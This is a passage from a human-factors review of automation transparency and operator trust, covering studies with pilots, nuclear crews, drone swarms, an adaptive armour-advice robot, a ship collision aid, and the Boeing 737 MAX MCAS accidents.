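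Even if pilots had agreed with the planner more often, that would not have been evidence of better judgement, because every recommendation was the safest option its algorithm could find. Pilots who stopped checking the recommendations did no worse as a result, so the NASA study can't distinguish pilots whose trust was well calibrated from pilots who had become complacent. In the convoy experiments, by contrast, a third of RoboLeader's recommendations were wrong, so operators who accepted them without checking made mistakes.

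The reasons also may not have conveyed the planner's method well. In an interview afterwards, one pilot proposed a decision method for the planner that was effectively the one it already used.

### Why the two groups of pilots responded differently

| | Military aviators | Airline pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Four continuous tasks at once | Diversions for six aircraft, in a set order |
| Time pressure | Seconds to respond to a light | Several decisions within a scenario |
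| Added information | Estimated workload and the limits for a handoff | Chance of a successful landing, then reasons |
| Work it could save | Little | Looking up weather and charts in separate menus |
| Quality of the automation | Similar to a novice | Best option the algorithm could find |

The most important difference seems to be the kind of information. The chance of success showed an airline pilot how good a recommendation was and replaced facts she would otherwise have had to collect by opening menus. Pilots complained most about the number of these menus. The workload graph showed a military aviator the reason for a handoff, but she already had some idea of how busy she was, and the graph could not help her tune a radio or fill a tank.

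The military aviators could also see the automation make mistakes. For example, they heard static when it entered the wrong radio settings. An accurate explanation of why such a system would take over a task gives an operator no reason to think it will do the task well. The pilots who used the planner had no such obvious failures to weigh against its explanations.

Time pressure probably mattered too, but neither study varied it. A pilot choosing a runway could finish reading before deciding, whereas the military tasks continued while the aviator read. The two results may still be less different than they look, because the military study, with 24 people, could have been too small to detect a modest rise in trust. Its aviators rated the system's performance slightly higher with the transparent display (4.14 compared with 4.01).

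Both displays were called "transparent" even though they had little in common. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, make a similar complaint about experiments based on the SAT model. Experimenters, sometimes in the same laboratory, have put different information under the same level, so a result for "level 2" may not apply to the next display with that label. Skraaning and colleagues conclude that the evidence is not yet good enough to guide designers.

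### Nuclear crews: showing what a component does and what a procedure does

Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, ran three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scope simulator, which models a whole nuclear plant. Two studied automation that acts on individual parts of the plant. Examples are controllers, which hold a quantity such as a water level steady, and interlocks, which block an action until it is safe.

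Automatic devices can confuse an operator because they change the plant without her input. If she opens a valve and a controller closes another to compensate, she may see no effect and suspect a fault. The more transparent interface showed automatic activity beside the component concerned. It also had separate displays for following controllers and programs in detail, and gave spoken and written messages about what the automation was doing.

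Van de Merwe and colleagues report that crews with the transparent interface responded faster to minor and major upsets, detected more deviations in the plant, and achieved more of their goals, such as completing the steps of a start-up. The crews also rated the work as less demanding, even though they had more information to process.

In the second experiment, crews reported better situation awareness when spoken messages covered both what had failed and why, but not when they covered only what had failed. The crews were rating their own awareness, however, and van de Merwe and colleagues caution that the questionnaire may measure how confident people are in their awareness rather than how good it is.

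In the third experiment, the automation carried out whole operating procedures, including starting the plant from cold, while the crew watched and stepped in when necessary. One group had to infer what the automation was doing from the state of the plant. The other had two extra displays showing the current step, alerts, planned actions and past actions. These displays did not improve awareness, self-rated performance or goal achievement, and did not change reported workload. Crews with the extra displays detected fewer deviations and checked less of the plant's information.

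Skraaning and Jamieson conclude that designers should not assume that what works for components will work for automation that takes over the operators' procedures. Their experiments don't establish why. One possible reason is that information about a component gives the operator something she already wants to know, because she is trying to control that part of the plant herself. A list of the procedure's completed steps shows her what the automation did, but she still has to read the plant's instruments to find out whether it worked.

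The location of the information may also have contributed. Crews could see a controller's activity next to the component they were already watching, but they had to turn to other displays to follow the automated procedure. Location can't be the whole explanation, because the component experiments also included some separate displays. A direct test would show the procedure's progress beside the affected equipment in one condition and the same content on a separate screen in another.

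### How reading can reduce awareness

The fear that more information will harm operators rests on a simple mechanism.

1. The operator looks at the new information and reads it.
2. Reading takes attention away from her main task, especially if she needs her eyes for both.
3. The main task changes while she reads, so her picture of it goes out of date.
4. She notices changes late, understands less of what is happening and predicts the next events less well.
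5. She either makes more mistakes or works harder to catch up.

The warning lights in the Army battery can illustrate how reading a display causes an aviator to miss signals. Each light stays on for five seconds. Suppose an aviator needs one second to see it and press the button, and she reads a panel for six seconds without looking up. She will miss any light that comes on in the first two seconds, which is about one in thirty if she reads the panel once a minute and lights come on at random. If she splits the six seconds into three separate two-second glances, she misses none. A display that people can read at a glance may therefore do no harm, even if they look at it often.

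Some studies support the early steps. In one that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, people monitoring a robot looked at the display for longer at a time when it included reasons, predictions and uncertainty. In another, people reported a higher workload with a more transparent display, and the researchers attributed this to the extra text. The Army aviators looked back less often at the joystick task (p = 0.009) and the fuel task (p = 0.025) when the workload panel was on the screen. Vogl and colleagues treat frequent looks at these tasks as a sign of good awareness, because both change quickly.

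Evidence for the later steps is weaker. The aviators' lower comprehension scores with the panel fit the mechanism, but their higher projection and monitoring scores do not. The nuclear crews who watched the automated procedure detected fewer deviations when they had the extra displays, without reporting a higher workload. The drop in verification fits two explanations. The crews may have been reading the displays instead of the instruments, or they may have seen the procedure going as planned and felt less need to check, which would be complacency rather than overload.

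Information can also reduce the demand on attention. The NASA pilots' rate of checking fell from about 63% to about 37% when they had an estimate of success. If looking up the weather and the approach chart takes 40 seconds and reading the estimate takes five, the estimate would save an average of about ten seconds per recommendation, twice the time it takes to read. But the pilot saves this time by checking less, so the saving is worthwhile only if the estimate is reliable. The nuclear crews saved effort more safely when the interface showed what each controller was doing, because they didn't have to work this out themselves.

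This may be why experiments rarely find a rise in workload. Only two of the studies that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed found one. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2024) likewise notes that most studies have found that more transparent advice does not slow decisions and sometimes speeds them up. However, most of those experiments asked people to judge one recommendation at a time or to watch an agent. The mechanism should be strongest when several urgent tasks compete for the operator's visual attention. Some designers have responded by building systems that vary transparency automatically.

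### Automation that runs unseen

If extra information takes effort to read, designers could leave some automation off the display. Skraaning and colleagues point out that "transparent" has two opposite meanings in engineering. In research on operators, it usually means that people can see how the automation works, while in fields such as remote control it means that people can focus on the task without noticing the automation. A surgeon who operates a robotic arm from a console, for example, wants to feel that she is moving the instrument herself.

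They give electronic stability control, which corrects a car's loss of grip during braking and steering, as an example of automation that should run unseen. It saves thousands of lives a year, and they see little reason to tell the driver how it works. A driver in a skid has no time to read an explanation, and reading it wouldn't help her choose a better action.

They also argue that a plant in which every automatic device reported its activity would almost certainly overload its operators. They cite a 2009 simulator experiment as evidence that such information can distract people from their core tasks, and refer to the 2019 paper for details. The 2009 experiment is therefore probably one of the three nuclear experiments already described, rather than independent support.

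Hiding a function makes sense only if it is fail-safe, so that the operator never has to step in. Operators gain nothing from hundreds of reports that a device worked normally, but they may badly need a report that it failed. This suggests a display that stays blank until something fails. Skraaning and colleagues also consider a middle option they call translucent automation, in which operators can get a simplified explanation when they need one without having to understand how the whole system works.

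Both solutions have a weakness. A device can report a failure only if it can detect one, and a device that acts on a faulty sensor may appear to be working perfectly, as happened in two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. Operators who have never heard of the device will not know what to look for, or that they can ask for an explanation. Skraaning and colleagues conclude that designers should decide what to hide only after realistic tests with operators, and they found no established guidance for this choice.

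## Drone swarms and a reconnaissance robot: adjusting how much the machine explains

An interface can be more transparent at some moments than at others. To decide when to show more, a designer needs to know what transparency adds beyond a good track record. Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass (2020) studied this in *The reliability and transparency bases of trust in human-swarm interaction*, using a simulated swarm, a group of drones that one person supervises as a whole.

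### Two grounds for trusting a swarm

Thirty-two people supervised the swarm. According to Gegoff and colleagues in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, its advice was right either 70% or 90% of the time, with or without a transparent display. The researchers varied reliability and transparency separately, which let them compare the trust based on each.

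Reliability-based trust and transparency-based trust were both associated with high reliance and faster responses. Correct rejections, the share of bad advice that operators turned down, were lower with greater reliability-based trust and higher with greater transparency-based trust.

Eloy, Doherty and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust* that reliability-based trust increased reliance more than transparency-based trust did. The difference in rejections matters more to a designer, because even an operator who catches every error will rely heavily on a reliable swarm.

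The time it takes to check a recommendation could explain the pattern. In an invented example, accepting a bad recommendation wastes 60 seconds, and a check that always exposes the error takes ten. If the swarm is right 70% of the time, each check prevents an average of 18 seconds of waste, so checking is worthwhile. If it is right 90% of the time, each check prevents only six, and the operator loses less time by accepting every recommendation, including the wrong ones. A display that shortens the check to three seconds makes checking worthwhile again.

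A companion experiment, *Trust Mediating Reliability–Reliance Relationship in Supervisory Control of Human–Swarm Interactions* (2020), supports the claim about reliability. Thirty-two people supervised drones that searched for targets and recommended whether to collect them. When the advice was more reliable, people accepted more of the good advice and rejected less of the bad. The analysis indicated that reliability affected how much people relied on the advice partly by changing their trust.

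The evidence that transparency helps people reject bad advice is less consistent. Hussein and colleagues consider transparency especially necessary when the swarm is very reliable, but according to Gegoff and colleagues, its effects in Hussein's experiment did not depend on reliability. In Gegoff's experiment, 193 people chose between two unmanned vehicles with help from an aid that was 65% or 90% reliable. One display compared the aid's scores for the vehicles, and a fuller one also showed how the aid had calculated those scores.

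The fuller display stopped people from underusing the less reliable aid. With the more reliable aid, however, people rejected 65% of the bad advice with the fuller display and 67% with the simpler one. They may not have examined the extra information, since the aid was nearly always right. The simpler display also explained a good deal already, whereas Hussein compared transparency with no transparency.

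### A robot that recommends armour

If operators stop looking at explanations once they trust a machine, it might help for an interface to add information when they trust it too much. Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020), in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, built a system to do this. They first recruited 221 people online and analysed data from 196, after excluding 25 who took unusually long to respond.

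Each participant completed three simulated missions, searching 15 buildings per mission as fast as possible. On average, half of the buildings contained gunmen. Searching a building in light armour took three seconds, plus 20 seconds to recover if there were gunmen inside. Searching in heavy armour took seven seconds whether or not there were gunmen. A robot surveyed each building first and recommended which armour to wear. It was right 70% of the time, but participants did not know this.

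The robot's report had a different level of transparency in each mission:

- **Low:** whether the robot had detected gunmen, with its recommendation.
- **Medium:** the same report, plus a bar showing how much danger the robot's sensor had registered and the threshold for reporting gunmen.
- **High:** all of this, plus seven thermal images from inside the building.

The images differ in kind from the bar, because participants could look for gunmen in them and reach their own conclusion.

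The penalties make the robot's advice less useful than its accuracy suggests. This table gives the expected search time for someone who knows only that the robot is right 70% of the time.

| Robot recommends | Follow the advice | Reject the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Light armour | 9 seconds | 7 seconds |
| Heavy armour | 7 seconds | 17 seconds |

The operator should wear heavy armour in every building, whatever the robot recommends. Following a light-armour recommendation is worthwhile only if such recommendations are right more than 80% of the time. If she could read the images perfectly, she would save another 2.8 seconds on average when the robot recommended light armour and 1.2 seconds when it recommended heavy armour, minus the time she spent looking.

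### Estimating trust from behaviour

Because a program can't stop to give the operator a questionnaire before every building, Akash and colleagues inferred trust from whether participants followed the advice, and workload from how long they took to respond. They used a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. "Decision process" means that a program repeatedly chooses what to do, and "partially observable" means that the program has only indirect evidence of the operator's condition. "Markov" means that the next condition depends only on the present one and the latest action, much as trust in Lee and Moray's model of the pasteurisation plant depended on the previous trial.

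| Part of the model | In the armour study |
|---|---|
| States | Trust is low or high, and workload is low or high. Both are hidden. |
| Actions | The armour recommended, whether the previous recommendation was right, and the transparency level. |
| Observations | Whether the participant follows the advice, and her response time. |
| Transition probabilities | How likely each state is to follow another after a given action. |
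| Observation probabilities | How likely each response is from someone in a given state. |
| Reward | A penalty in seconds for time spent searching and deciding. |

An "action" here has three parts, but the program can set only the transparency level. The other two depend on the building and on the robot's last report. For simplicity, the researchers assumed that trust affects only whether people follow advice and that workload affects only how fast they respond.

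The program's belief is the probability it assigns to each state. After every decision, it updates that belief with this formula:

*b*′(*s*′) = *P*(*o* | *s*′) × Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *b*(*s*) / *P*(*o*)

Here *b*(*s*) is the old belief in state *s*, *a* is the action, *o* is the observation and *b*′(*s*′) is the new belief in state *s*′. The sum runs over all the old states, and *P*(*o*) is the overall chance of the observation. The following example uses invented numbers and leaves out workload.

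1. The program starts with a 70% belief that the operator's trust is high.
2. The robot makes a recommendation. High trust has a 90% chance of staying high after this action, and low trust has a 40% chance of becoming high. The predicted chance of high trust is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 75%.
3. The operator rejects the advice. People with high trust do so 20% of the time, and people with low trust 80% of the time.
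4. The chance of high trust and a rejection is 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15. The chance of low trust and a rejection is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20.
5. The new belief in high trust is 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.20), or about 43%. If the operator had accepted the advice, it would have been 92%.

The program then chooses the transparency level with the best expected reward. Suppose an operator with high trust would lose nine seconds with medium transparency and eight with high transparency, while an operator with low trust would lose seven and ten. If the program estimates a 43% chance that the operator has high trust, the expected loss is 7.9 seconds for medium transparency and 9.1 for high, so it chooses medium. If it estimates a 92% chance, the expected losses are 8.8 and 8.2 seconds, so it chooses high transparency and adds the images.

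In the real system, these costs also cover later buildings, each counting slightly less than the one before. Solving the full problem exactly can take too long, so Akash and colleagues used an approximation that treats the operator's state as known after the next step. Because of this approximation, the program never chooses a transparency level in order to learn more about the operator.

### What the model found about transparency and trust

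In the fitted model, participants had an 87% chance of starting with high trust. After that, the effect of transparency depended mostly on whether they already trusted the robot.

In three of the four combinations of recommendation and previous experience, high transparency was the level most likely to move people from high trust to low. In the same three combinations, low transparency was the least likely to move people from low trust to high. If the robot's previous recommendation had been right, low transparency was the best way to keep trust high. When the robot recommended heavy armour, medium transparency was the most likely to restore lost trust. (The exception to the first two patterns was a recommendation of heavy armour just after a mistake.)

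More transparency therefore tended to lower trust that was high and raise trust that was low. However, "trust" in this model is almost the same as compliance. People in the low-trust state rejected the advice 99.7% of the time, and people in the high-trust state accepted it 97.9% of the time. With those figures, the rejection in the worked example would have cut the estimated probability of high trust from 75% to 6%.

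Participants could produce this pattern by judging each recommendation on its merits, without any change in their trust. A participant who read every set of images perfectly and followed the advice only when it was right would accept 70% of recommendations and reject 30%, regardless of what she did last time. In the model, she would appear to lose and regain trust often, though her opinion of the robot might never have changed. The fitted transitions are therefore better evidence that the images helped people judge each recommendation than that the images changed anyone's trust.

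A measure of trust that didn't depend on compliance would help to separate the two. Eloy and colleagues recorded brain activity with light sensors while 38 students worked in pairs with a software agent. They found it feasible to use the 15 seconds of data before a student's decision to predict whether she would trust the agent. This method still predicts a decision, so researchers would need to compare its predictions with what the students said about their trust at that moment.

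The effect of transparency on workload also depended on how high participants' workload already was. Higher transparency was usually more likely to raise workload from low to high, and the images were the most likely to keep it high. But participants whose workload was already high were more likely to return to low workload with medium transparency than with low transparency. Akash and colleagues suggest that the shortest report sometimes confused them, so they needed more time and effort to decide.

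### Adaptive transparency against fixed levels

The researchers made three versions of the adaptive program, each weighting search time against response time differently. The first weighted them equally. Since both penalties are in seconds, this amounts to minimising the total time, which is close to what participants had been told to do. That version never showed the images, because they slowed people down too much. In the other two, a second of search time counted as much as roughly 10 or 19 seconds of response time. Both versions showed the images when the participant's trust was probably very high.

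Akash and colleagues tested the programs in two further experiments. In one, 100 people completed one mission with the equal-weight version, one with the version that put the most weight on search time, and one with fixed high transparency. In the other, 97 people completed missions with the intermediate version, fixed medium transparency, and fixed high transparency.

Participants made the best armour decisions when they always had the images, but they decided faster with low or medium transparency. The adaptive versions came between fixed low and fixed high transparency on both measures. The intermediate adaptive version led to better but slower decisions than fixed medium transparency. Adapting the display therefore let designers trade accuracy against speed, but it did not beat the best fixed level on either.

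A cruder method might have achieved the same compromise. Showing the images for a random half of the buildings would presumably have given results between those of always and never showing them. A designer could also show them whenever the robot recommended light armour, because mistakes there did the most harm and reading the images perfectly would save more than twice as much time as it would for other recommendations. Neither rule requires an estimate of trust, but the researchers didn't test them.

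Some evidence from another task suggests that estimating trust is useful. In *When To Seek Help* (2024), a robot had to decide when to ask a person for assistance. A policy that accounted for the person's estimated trust led to better performance than the best policy that ignored trust.

The armour program may also have made poor use of the images. In its reward formula, advice is equally likely to be right whether the participant accepts or rejects it, so the images are useful only for making people more or less compliant in general. The formula leaves out their most obvious benefit, which is helping people reject wrong recommendations and accept right ones. A program that included this benefit might have shown the images more often.

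### Does a changing display become unpredictable?

An operator learns where to look on a display and what each part of it means. If the display keeps changing for reasons she can't see, it may become less predictable and so harder to use. She may also misread the changes. For example, a participant who has noticed that images sometimes appear might take their absence as a sign that the building is safe, when the program left them out because it estimated that her trust was low.

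Akash and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. Their program sometimes changed the transparency level rapidly from one building to the next, but they had fitted the model to missions in which the level stayed the same. The model therefore leaves out any effect of the changes themselves on trust and workload.

*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence. In its first experiment, 73 students chose between unmanned vehicles with advice from an aid that was right 80% of the time. Across 100 missions, the display switched at random between a sparse version and a full one that showed how the aid had scored each vehicle. The full display did not make students significantly better at telling good advice from bad, although it had done so in the researchers' earlier studies. The researchers suggest that the switching disrupted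 the strategies students were developing, but they had also added a six-second preview of each mission, which could have made the full display less useful.

Their second experiment, with 88 new students, removed the preview and kept each display constant for 50 missions. In the first set of missions, students judged the advice equally well with either display. In the last set, students with the full display were better at judging the advice than those with the sparse one (p = 0.03). This fits the idea that people need practice with a stable display before they can use the extra information. However, the researchers changed both the preview and the switching, so the difference between the experiments can't be attributed to switching alone.

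The switching in the first experiment was also random. A program that adds information when the operator needs it might help enough to outweigh the disruption. A researcher could test this by giving one group a display that adapts to each person, then replaying each person's sequence of displays to someone in a second group. Both groups would see the same number of changes, but only the first group's changes would match their own behaviour.

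Letting operators change the display themselves would remove the surprise. Tatasciore and colleagues also tested this kind of display, which they called adaptable to distinguish it from one that changes automatically. Students asked for the full version on 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, and about a fifth of the students never did. Decisions were no more accurate with the adaptable display than with either fixed display. In the first experiment, workload ratings were also higher with the adaptable display.

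Students requested the full display more often for missions they considered difficult, but not significantly more often when a mistake would cost them more money (40% of missions compared with 37%). Operators may therefore fail to ask for information when an error would be most serious, which is a reason to have the system provide it automatically in those cases.

It is also uncertain how much trust would suffer if the machine behaved less predictably. *Towards understanding the impact of swarm motion on human trust* describes 20 trials in which novices used a robot swarm as an automated cloakroom. The robots moved in either a grid-like pattern or a looser, adaptive one, while the researchers kept the swarm's performance the same. The type of motion affected how predictable people found the swarm, but trust depended mainly on its performance and reliability. Unlike a robot's path, a display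 is something an operator has to read to do her job, so unpredictable changes to it could harm her decisions even if her trust stayed the same.

A simple public rule would avoid much of the difficulty. If the images appear every time the robot recommends light armour, the operator can learn in a few trials when to expect them. A display that depends on a hidden estimate of her trust would be hard to predict, and she might behave differently if she knew about the estimate. For example, an operator who wanted to see the images could follow a few recommendations without question until the program classified her as too trusting.

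## The Boeing 737 MAX: a control function pilots were not told about

Operators benefit from a rule about when an automatic system acts only if they know the rule. The Boeing 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could lower the aircraft's nose without any command from the pilots. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals and training. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people, after false sensor readings triggered MCAS. Nobody measured these pilots' trust, so the accidents are evidence about what happens when operators have to override a system they don't understand, rather than about trust itself.

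### How MCAS lowered the nose

An airliner has a small wing at its tail called the horizontal stabiliser. Pilots tilt it, or "trim", so they don't have to keep pushing or pulling on the control column. They normally trim with electric switches, but can also turn a wheel by hand.

The MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, the 737 NG. Boeing's tests showed that they tended to raise the nose when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was already high. A wing stalls if this angle gets too large, so Boeing added MCAS to counteract the tendency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) sets out the sequence in NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019):

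1. The pilots are flying without the autopilot, with the wing flaps fully retracted.
2. The measured angle of attack passes a threshold that depends on speed.
3. MCAS tilts the stabiliser to lower the nose.
4. A pilot can stop or reverse the movement with the trim switches. If the reading is still high five seconds after she releases them, MCAS lowers the nose again.

The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight. Boeing first limited each activation to 0.6 degrees of stabiliser movement, then raised the limit to 2.5 degrees so that MCAS would work at low speeds. The stabiliser could move only 4.2 degrees nose-down. These figures come from the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee.

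Suppose a pilot reverses two-thirds of each full movement. The stabiliser is still 0.83 degrees out of position after the first correction and 1.67 degrees after the second. The third movement then takes it to 4.17 degrees, almost as far as it will go.

### Three flights with a false reading

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air aircraft took off from Denpasar with a newly fitted left sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. The captain's control column began to shake, a warning of a stall, and messages appeared about conflicting airspeed and altitude readings. After the crew raised the flaps, MCAS began to lower the nose. An off-duty pilot in the spare seat told the captain that the aircraft was diving.

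The captain decided that the aircraft had a runaway stabiliser, a fault for which 737 pilots memorise a procedure, and turned off the electric trim with the cutout switches. That took 3 minutes and 40 seconds, during which MCAS activated 12 times. The crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight and landed in Jakarta.

The next morning, the same aircraft took off as flight 610 with a different crew. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times with the trim switches, while the first officer searched for and read a checklist about unreliable airspeed. Then the captain handed over control without mentioning how much he had been trimming. In the next 47 seconds, according to KNKT's timeline, MCAS trimmed the nose down for about 23 seconds in total and the first officer trimmed it up for about ten. He pulled on the column with up to 103 pounds of force but could not hold the nose up. All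 189 people on board died.

Just after take-off on 10 March 2019, the left sensor of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 began to read 59 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS lowered the nose for nine seconds, and the captain reversed only part of the movement. After a second activation, the pilots discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them. The stabiliser was still out of position, so they had to keep pulling back on the controls, and preliminary findings indicated that they could not trim by hand. About half a minute before impact, the electric trim was evidently on again. MCAS activated once more, and the aircraft dived, killing all 157 people on board.

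### What pilots knew about the aircraft

In March 2016, Boeing decided to extend MCAS to low speeds. That month it also began discussing with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) a proposal to remove MCAS from the operations manual and from the tables of differences between the NG and the MAX. The FAA accepted the proposal. KNKT found that these discussions did not consider the kind of failure that later occurred.

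Boeing also had a reason to keep the list of differences short. It wanted the MAX to handle so much like the NG that pilots would not need simulator training, and it added MCAS partly for that purpose. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) identifies training without a simulator as a design objective. It also reports that Boeing rejected the idea of an MCAS indicator light. Pilots could see the trim wheel turn when MCAS moved the stabiliser, but no display showed why.

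Boeing intended every MAX to show the message "AOA DISAGREE" when the two angle-of-attack sensors gave different readings. Because of a software error, the message worked only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack indicator, which Lion Air had not chosen. Boeing concluded that the error was not a safety issue and planned to correct it in the next display update. Pilots who knew the message from the earlier 737 NG could reasonably have taken its absence as a sign that the sensors agreed.

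### The case for leaving MCAS out

Boeing's reasoning, as KNKT reports it, was that MCAS ran in the background, that crews would not encounter it in normal operation, and that they already knew the procedure for dealing with a fault. US regulations also tell manufacturers to leave out information that is unrelated to airworthiness or outside the crew's control. A stronger version of the argument would go like this:

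1. An airliner has more automatic functions than a pilot can keep in mind during an emergency.
2. She may have only seconds to act, which is too little time to work out which function has failed.
3. She therefore needs a procedure that starts from what she can see and feel and works whatever the cause.
4. The runaway-stabiliser procedure meets this need, because turning off the electric trim stops any unwanted electric movement.
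5. A description of MCAS would add nothing to the procedure, and learning it would take time from more useful training.

Two of the flights seem to support this. The crew from Denpasar saved their aircraft without having heard of MCAS. Flight 302 crashed even though Boeing had sent information about MCAS to every MAX operator four months earlier, as the NTSB pointed out in 2023.

The argument fails at the fourth step, because a procedure that starts from symptoms works only if pilots recognise them. In a typical runaway, the stabiliser keeps moving. MCAS stopped by itself within about ten seconds, or sooner if pilots used the trim switches, and then paused for five seconds. The 737's older speed trim system also moves the stabiliser automatically. Even the captain who had found the right switches reported that this system had been "running to the wrong direction".

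Experience with earlier 737s could also mislead pilots. They had learned that pulling back on the column interrupts nose-down electric trim, but Boeing had designed the MAX to disable this feature whenever MCAS was operating. The plant operator who kept correcting for a pump after an engineer had repaired it was misled by experience in the same way.

Boeing's tests were unlikely to reveal the problem. In a simulator, its pilots responded to a moving stabiliser, but the NTSB found that the tests left out the shaking column and conflicting instruments that a false sensor reading would also produce. Boeing followed FAA guidance in assuming that pilots would respond within three seconds. The crew from Denpasar started pulling on the column that quickly, but even with a third pilot and a briefing about the new sensor, they took 220 seconds to find the solution.

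The safety assessment also undermines the claim that pilots had no need to know about MCAS. Boeing expected pilots to counter a false activation, so it rated one as "major", the category below "hazardous". That rating allowed MCAS to depend on a single sensor, which meant it was not fail-safe.

### Which facts would have helped

A few facts could have changed what the crews did, though the defence is right that most of the engineering detail would have been useless in the air.

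| Fact | Likely use during the emergency |
|---|---|
| MCAS can lower the nose repeatedly, and the cutout switches stop it | High: links the symptoms to a procedure pilots know |
| MCAS works only with the flaps fully retracted | High, if the aircraft is slow enough to fly with flaps out |
| Turning off the trim leaves the stabiliser where it is, so relieve the force on the column first | High, especially on flight 302 |
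| The two angle-of-attack sensors disagree | Moderate: suggests that the stall warning is false, but does not explain the trim |
| The new engines affect handling at high angles of attack | None |

The crew of flight 610 came close to discovering that MCAS operated only with the flaps retracted. After MCAS first lowered the nose, they extended the flaps again for about two minutes, and it stopped activating. When they retracted the flaps, it resumed. A crew who knew about this connection would have had a good reason to leave the flaps out while they looked for the fault.

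A working AOA DISAGREE message might have helped more on the ground than in flight. The captain of the flight from Denpasar reported the messages he had seen, but not the shaking control column or his use of the cutout switches. The engineer in Jakarta therefore followed the steps for conflicting altitudes, which did not include the test of the angle-of-attack readings found in the steps for AOA DISAGREE. KNKT thinks the captain would most likely have reported an AOA DISAGREE message, and the engineer could then have found the bad sensor before flight 610 took off.

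Flight 302 is a harder test, because its crew knew enough to discuss the cutout switches. They needed to trim until the force on the column was gone and only then turn off the electric trim. A written notice can give that sequence, but following it amid a stall warning and conflicting instruments takes practice. Regulators had ordered airlines to give pilots Boeing's instructions but had not required formal training, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*.

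Investigators disagree about how much weight to give the crew's actions. Ethiopia's investigators named MCAS's repeated nose-down inputs in their statement of probable cause, which appears in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. The NTSB argued that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures, and called the Ethiopian finding about missing MCAS documentation misleading. *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines*, from the French investigation agency BEA, also lists inappropriate crew actions in its heading. Even if pilots could have recovered, that does not mean the notice prepared them adequately, because a sound procedure can still be hard to carry out for the first time in an emergency.

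Both accidents had causes besides missing information. Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors for the Lion Air crash (Molloy, 2019, *Lion Air Flight 610*). A repair company had probably miscalibrated the sensor. The first officer was slow to find the checklist, and an air traffic controller gave the crew eight heading changes after they reported a flight control problem. The NTSB concluded that something, most likely a bird, had knocked the vane off the sensor on flight 302.

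### Changing the system, the display and the training

The most effective remedy was to change MCAS itself. After the accidents, Boeing revised the software so that MCAS turns on only if both sensors agree and activates only once in response to a false reading. Boeing also limited MCAS so that pilots can always override it with the control column. The sensors differed by at least 20 degrees on all three flights, so requiring them to agree would probably have been enough to keep MCAS off.

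The crews would still have faced a false stall warning and conflicting instruments, but other 737 crews had coped with similar warnings. Boeing's records from 2001 to 2018 include 26 other 737 flights on which the column shook, and 18 of those crews returned to the airport. Redesigning the system is a third option besides training operators and improving their displays. It reduces what operators need to understand, and it protects a pilot who has forgotten her training or misread a message.

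The main correction to the display was making the AOA DISAGREE message work. The FAA required this on every MAX before the aircraft could return to service, and it approved that return in November 2020. The message can help pilots and engineers identify a bad sensor, but it doesn't show a pilot what to do first. The NTSB therefore recommended that the FAA develop standards for diagnostic tools that show the most urgent action when several alerts appear at once. One bad sensor had set off several warnings on each flight, so a display that traced them to a single cause could help pilots more, with less to read.

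Boeing also revised the manuals and training, and the FAA required pilots to practise in a simulator. This gave them practice in recognising an intermittent trim fault and recovering from it, which the written notice had not. KNKT had found that the original course for pilots moving to the MAX did not review the runaway-stabiliser procedure. Training still depends on pilots remembering a procedure they may never use, whereas the revised software works even if they forget it. Because airlines adopted the new software, display and training together, the MAX's later safety record can't show how much each contributed.

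## Ship collision advice and driver assistance: instruction compared with display

Unlike the airlines that returned the 737 MAX to service, experimenters can change training and displays one at a time. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) studied both instruction and display with an automated aid for avoiding collisions at sea. People seemed to use the aid better after instructions that explained which factors it used, but showing them its confidence in each recommendation had no detectable benefit. The experiments are weak evidence that instruction works better than display.

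### Explaining the aid beforehand

The participant steers a ship on a simplified chart while another ship approaches. The rules of the sea generally require her to turn right and pass behind it, but breaking this rule by turning left is sometimes the better choice. After 16 seconds, an aid called Caskade recommends turning left, turning right or staying on course, and she has eight seconds to pause the simulation and choose.

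Wickens and colleagues (2020) used an earlier version of Caskade that based its advice only on how far apart the ships would pass and how far the turn would take the participant off course. Many participants rejected its advice to turn left. Pharmer and colleagues added the rule to the calculation and told participants it was included. The new version gives each turn a penalty of up to one point for distance, detour and rule-breaking, then recommends the turn with the lower total.

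Suppose a left turn scores 0.1 for distance, 0.3 for detour and 1 for breaking the rule, while a right turn scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0. Caskade recommends the left turn because its total is lower, at 1.4 compared with 1.6. A participant who knows that the calculation includes the rule has a reason to accept this advice, because the left turn has the better total even with the penalty.

Seventy-two psychology students each completed 40 encounters. Caskade recommended a turn in 32 of them, and four of those recommendations were wrong. The students knew that Caskade made mistakes, but not how often.

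| Advice followed | Earlier study | After the new instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice to turn left | 48% | 61% |
| Wrong advice | 85% | 68% |

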